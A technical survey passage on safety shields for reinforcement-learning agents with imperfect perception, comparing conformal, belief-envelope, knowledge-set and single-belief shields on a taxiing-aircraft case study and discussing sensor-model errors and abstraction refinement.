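In the case study, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot takes the aircraft's place in a simulator, and a neural network estimates its position from camera images. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them to set the size of the predicted sets. The model has 15 states, one for each combination of five distances from the centre line and three headings. The aircraft can go left, right or straight ahead, and it fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

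Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% produced larger sets and fewer failures, but the aircraft got stuck much more often. At 95%, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's best answer, but at higher levels it often completed fewer. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck aircraft could stop, take another picture or alert a human operator, though stopping is reasonable only on the ground, since an aircraft in the air cannot stop.

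The 95% applies to a single image, so the study does not establish a safety guarantee for the whole system. If errors were independent, the chance that 30 sets in a row all contain the true state would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The shield also changes which positions the aircraft visits, so later images may not resemble the test images. Scarbro and colleagues leave guarantees for single actions and for whole runs to future work.

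There is a proven bound for agents that see the full state. If the shield allows only actions whose risk is at most λ, and the agent never gets stuck, the probability of an error within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is about 96%, which is too high to give much assurance.

### Belief envelopes

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tracks probabilities over time and allows for uncertainty about the sensor's error rates by giving each rate a range instead of a single number. The method requires the agent's movements to follow known probabilities.

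The ranges come from applying a standard method to labelled test data. For example, if a sensor makes no error in 72 tests in a given state, the method puts its error rate between 0 and 5% with 95% confidence. More tests give a narrower range.

Different error rates lead to different beliefs, so the shield keeps a belief envelope, which contains every belief that the error-rate ranges permit. In Scarbro and Mangal's version, the envelope consists of a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state.

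1. After each action and reading, it computes new bounds by linear programming. The bounds may be wider than necessary but never too narrow.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the envelope, that the current state is one where a full-observation shield would allow the action.
3. It allows the action if this probability is at least a chosen threshold β.

In one of their examples, an object that doesn't move is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest new probability of state 1 comes from the least favourable values:

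(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

The most favourable values give 27/31, or about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when β is 0.5 and blocks it when β is 0.6.

This is still the state-by-state rule, but with some tolerance for unlikely states. If the robot without the sensor is equally likely to start at y = 0 or y = 1, then north and east each have a score of 1/2 at x = 4, so any threshold above 1/2 blocks both. Scarbro and Mangal start from a full-observation shield because computing a shield directly over beliefs scales poorly when error rates are uncertain.

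Their guarantee has two layers. Suppose that every action allowed by the full-observation shield keeps the agent in the safe region with probability at least γ. Then, with a chosen confidence that the test data produced correct ranges, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

In the experiments, γ is 1. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guarantee is 36%, although the agent avoided failure in 66% of the taxiing runs at that setting. The bound falls quickly as the number of steps H grows because it is based on the worst case at every step.

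### The cost in stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields, including the knowledge-set shield of Carr and colleagues, on two examples in which a single reading leaves the state unclear. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 possible readings, and its error rates come from real perception data. The maze has 50 states but only three possible readings. The table shows the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck or finished safely, with each threshold set to give the fewest failures.

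| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Stuck | Safe | Maze: failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Knowledge sets | 9 | 91 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Single belief | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 | 16 | 52.5 | 31.5 |
| Belief envelope | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 | 5.5 | 80.5 | 14 |

The knowledge-set shield treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49. In the taxiing model, no knowledge set is winning, so the shield has no safe action to allow. Its guarantee applies only to play that starts from a winning set, so the 9% of runs that failed do not contradict it.

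The single-belief shield, which uses one estimate of each error rate, fails more often than the envelope but can finish more runs. With the threshold set to maximize safe runs, it completes 63% of the taxiing runs and fails in 36%, while the envelope completes 53%. Which shield is better depends on how much worse a crash is than a stop.

Envelopes are also slow. In the taxiing example, the envelope shield takes about 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. Envelopes were impractical for a fuel-planning game with 344 states, where the single-belief shield could avoid all failures only by getting stuck in 84% of runs. In a pole-balancing example, each reading almost identifies the state, and even the simplest shield completed 98.5% of runs without getting stuck.

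A separate comparison used the simulated taxiing data from the conformal study. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95% confidence, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The envelope shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. The single-belief shield failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%.

### When the sensor model is wrong

A shield with a wrong sensor model can cause the error it is meant to prevent. Suppose yo reads 0 when y is 1, but the shield's model excludes this case, so the shield treats y as 0. At x = 4 it blocks east, which would take the robot through the door, and allows only north. The robot moves to y = 2, where the door is closed. Later readings cannot correct the mistake, because the true state is no longer in the knowledge set.

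Carr and colleagues prove that their shields tolerate some errors in the model of the agent's movements. If the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the model may include impossible moves, because these only make the knowledge sets larger and the shield more cautious, but it must not omit a possible move. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the possible moves, because an impossible move might appear to lead to the goal. Both results assume that the observation model is correct. Adding possible readings to the observation model would make the shield more cautious in the same way, but with too many of them, no knowledge set is winning.

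For probabilistic shields, Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change after testing:

- A new controller may visit some states more often. This can invalidate a conformal guarantee, which is an average over the states in the test data. It does not affect an interval model, which has a separate range for each state.
- Fog or different lighting may change the error rates within a state. The interval model covers this only if the new rates stay within its ranges.

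The test of the second kind of change used whichever error rates within the ranges made the agent fail most often. At the settings with the fewest failures, the envelope's failure rate in the taxiing example rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but its rate of stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. The guarantee does not hold for error rates outside the ranges.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles errors in predicting how other agents move. Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the regions where those agents are predicted to be when earlier predictions prove wrong, and shrinks them when they prove right. At every step, the method treats these regions as unsafe and recomputes which knowledge sets are winning for a limited number of steps ahead.

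The agent's own movements may also be uncertain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) learns the probabilities of moves from samples and builds a shield for the worst case that fits the data. The interval shield instead takes the movements as known and the sensor's errors as uncertain.

### Could abstraction refinement build a shield?

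No published shield appears to use counterexample-guided refinement under partial observation. The closest method, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, is for tracking a moving target. It refines groups of possible locations but produces a strategy for one task instead of a set of allowed actions.

Refinement could help because all the knowledge-set shields above need a finite list of states. Shields for infinite state spaces usually divide the space into a grid and assume full observation. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) reports that a coarse grid is rarely enough and a fine one usually takes too much computation, so it changes the coordinates to make a coarse grid fit the problem better. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) compresses the finished shield into a decision tree. Refinement would instead add detail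 only where a counterexample shows that it matters.

The abstract game from Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's method could serve as a shield with little change. Its current abstract state always covers the real knowledge set, so the shield could allow an action whenever every abstract state that may follow is winning. The designer could also use a counterexample to find out whether an agent is stuck because the abstraction is too coarse or because the agent needs a better sensor.

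However, the refinement loop stops as soon as it finds one winning strategy. The abstract game may then prove only a few actions safe, and the shield would block all the others. For the robot with the sensor yo, the predicates might show that going north immediately is safe without showing that going north later is also safe. A less restrictive shield would need further refinement that treats each blocked action as a new loss to explain. An action may be safe in some of the knowledge sets covered by an abstract state and unsafe in others, so the loop would have to separate these cases. In an infinite game this could go on forever, but the designer could stop at any time and still have a safe shield.

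Another obstacle is that counterexample trees grow exponentially, and a learning agent may run for hundreds of steps. The method also needs formulas that relate readings to states, and nobody has a practical formula for the image a camera produces at each position. A table of possible classifier outputs could replace such a formula, but in the taxiing example the tree formula would then show a real loss, which adding predicates cannot change. A shield for such a sensor needs error rates, which the refinement loop cannot use.
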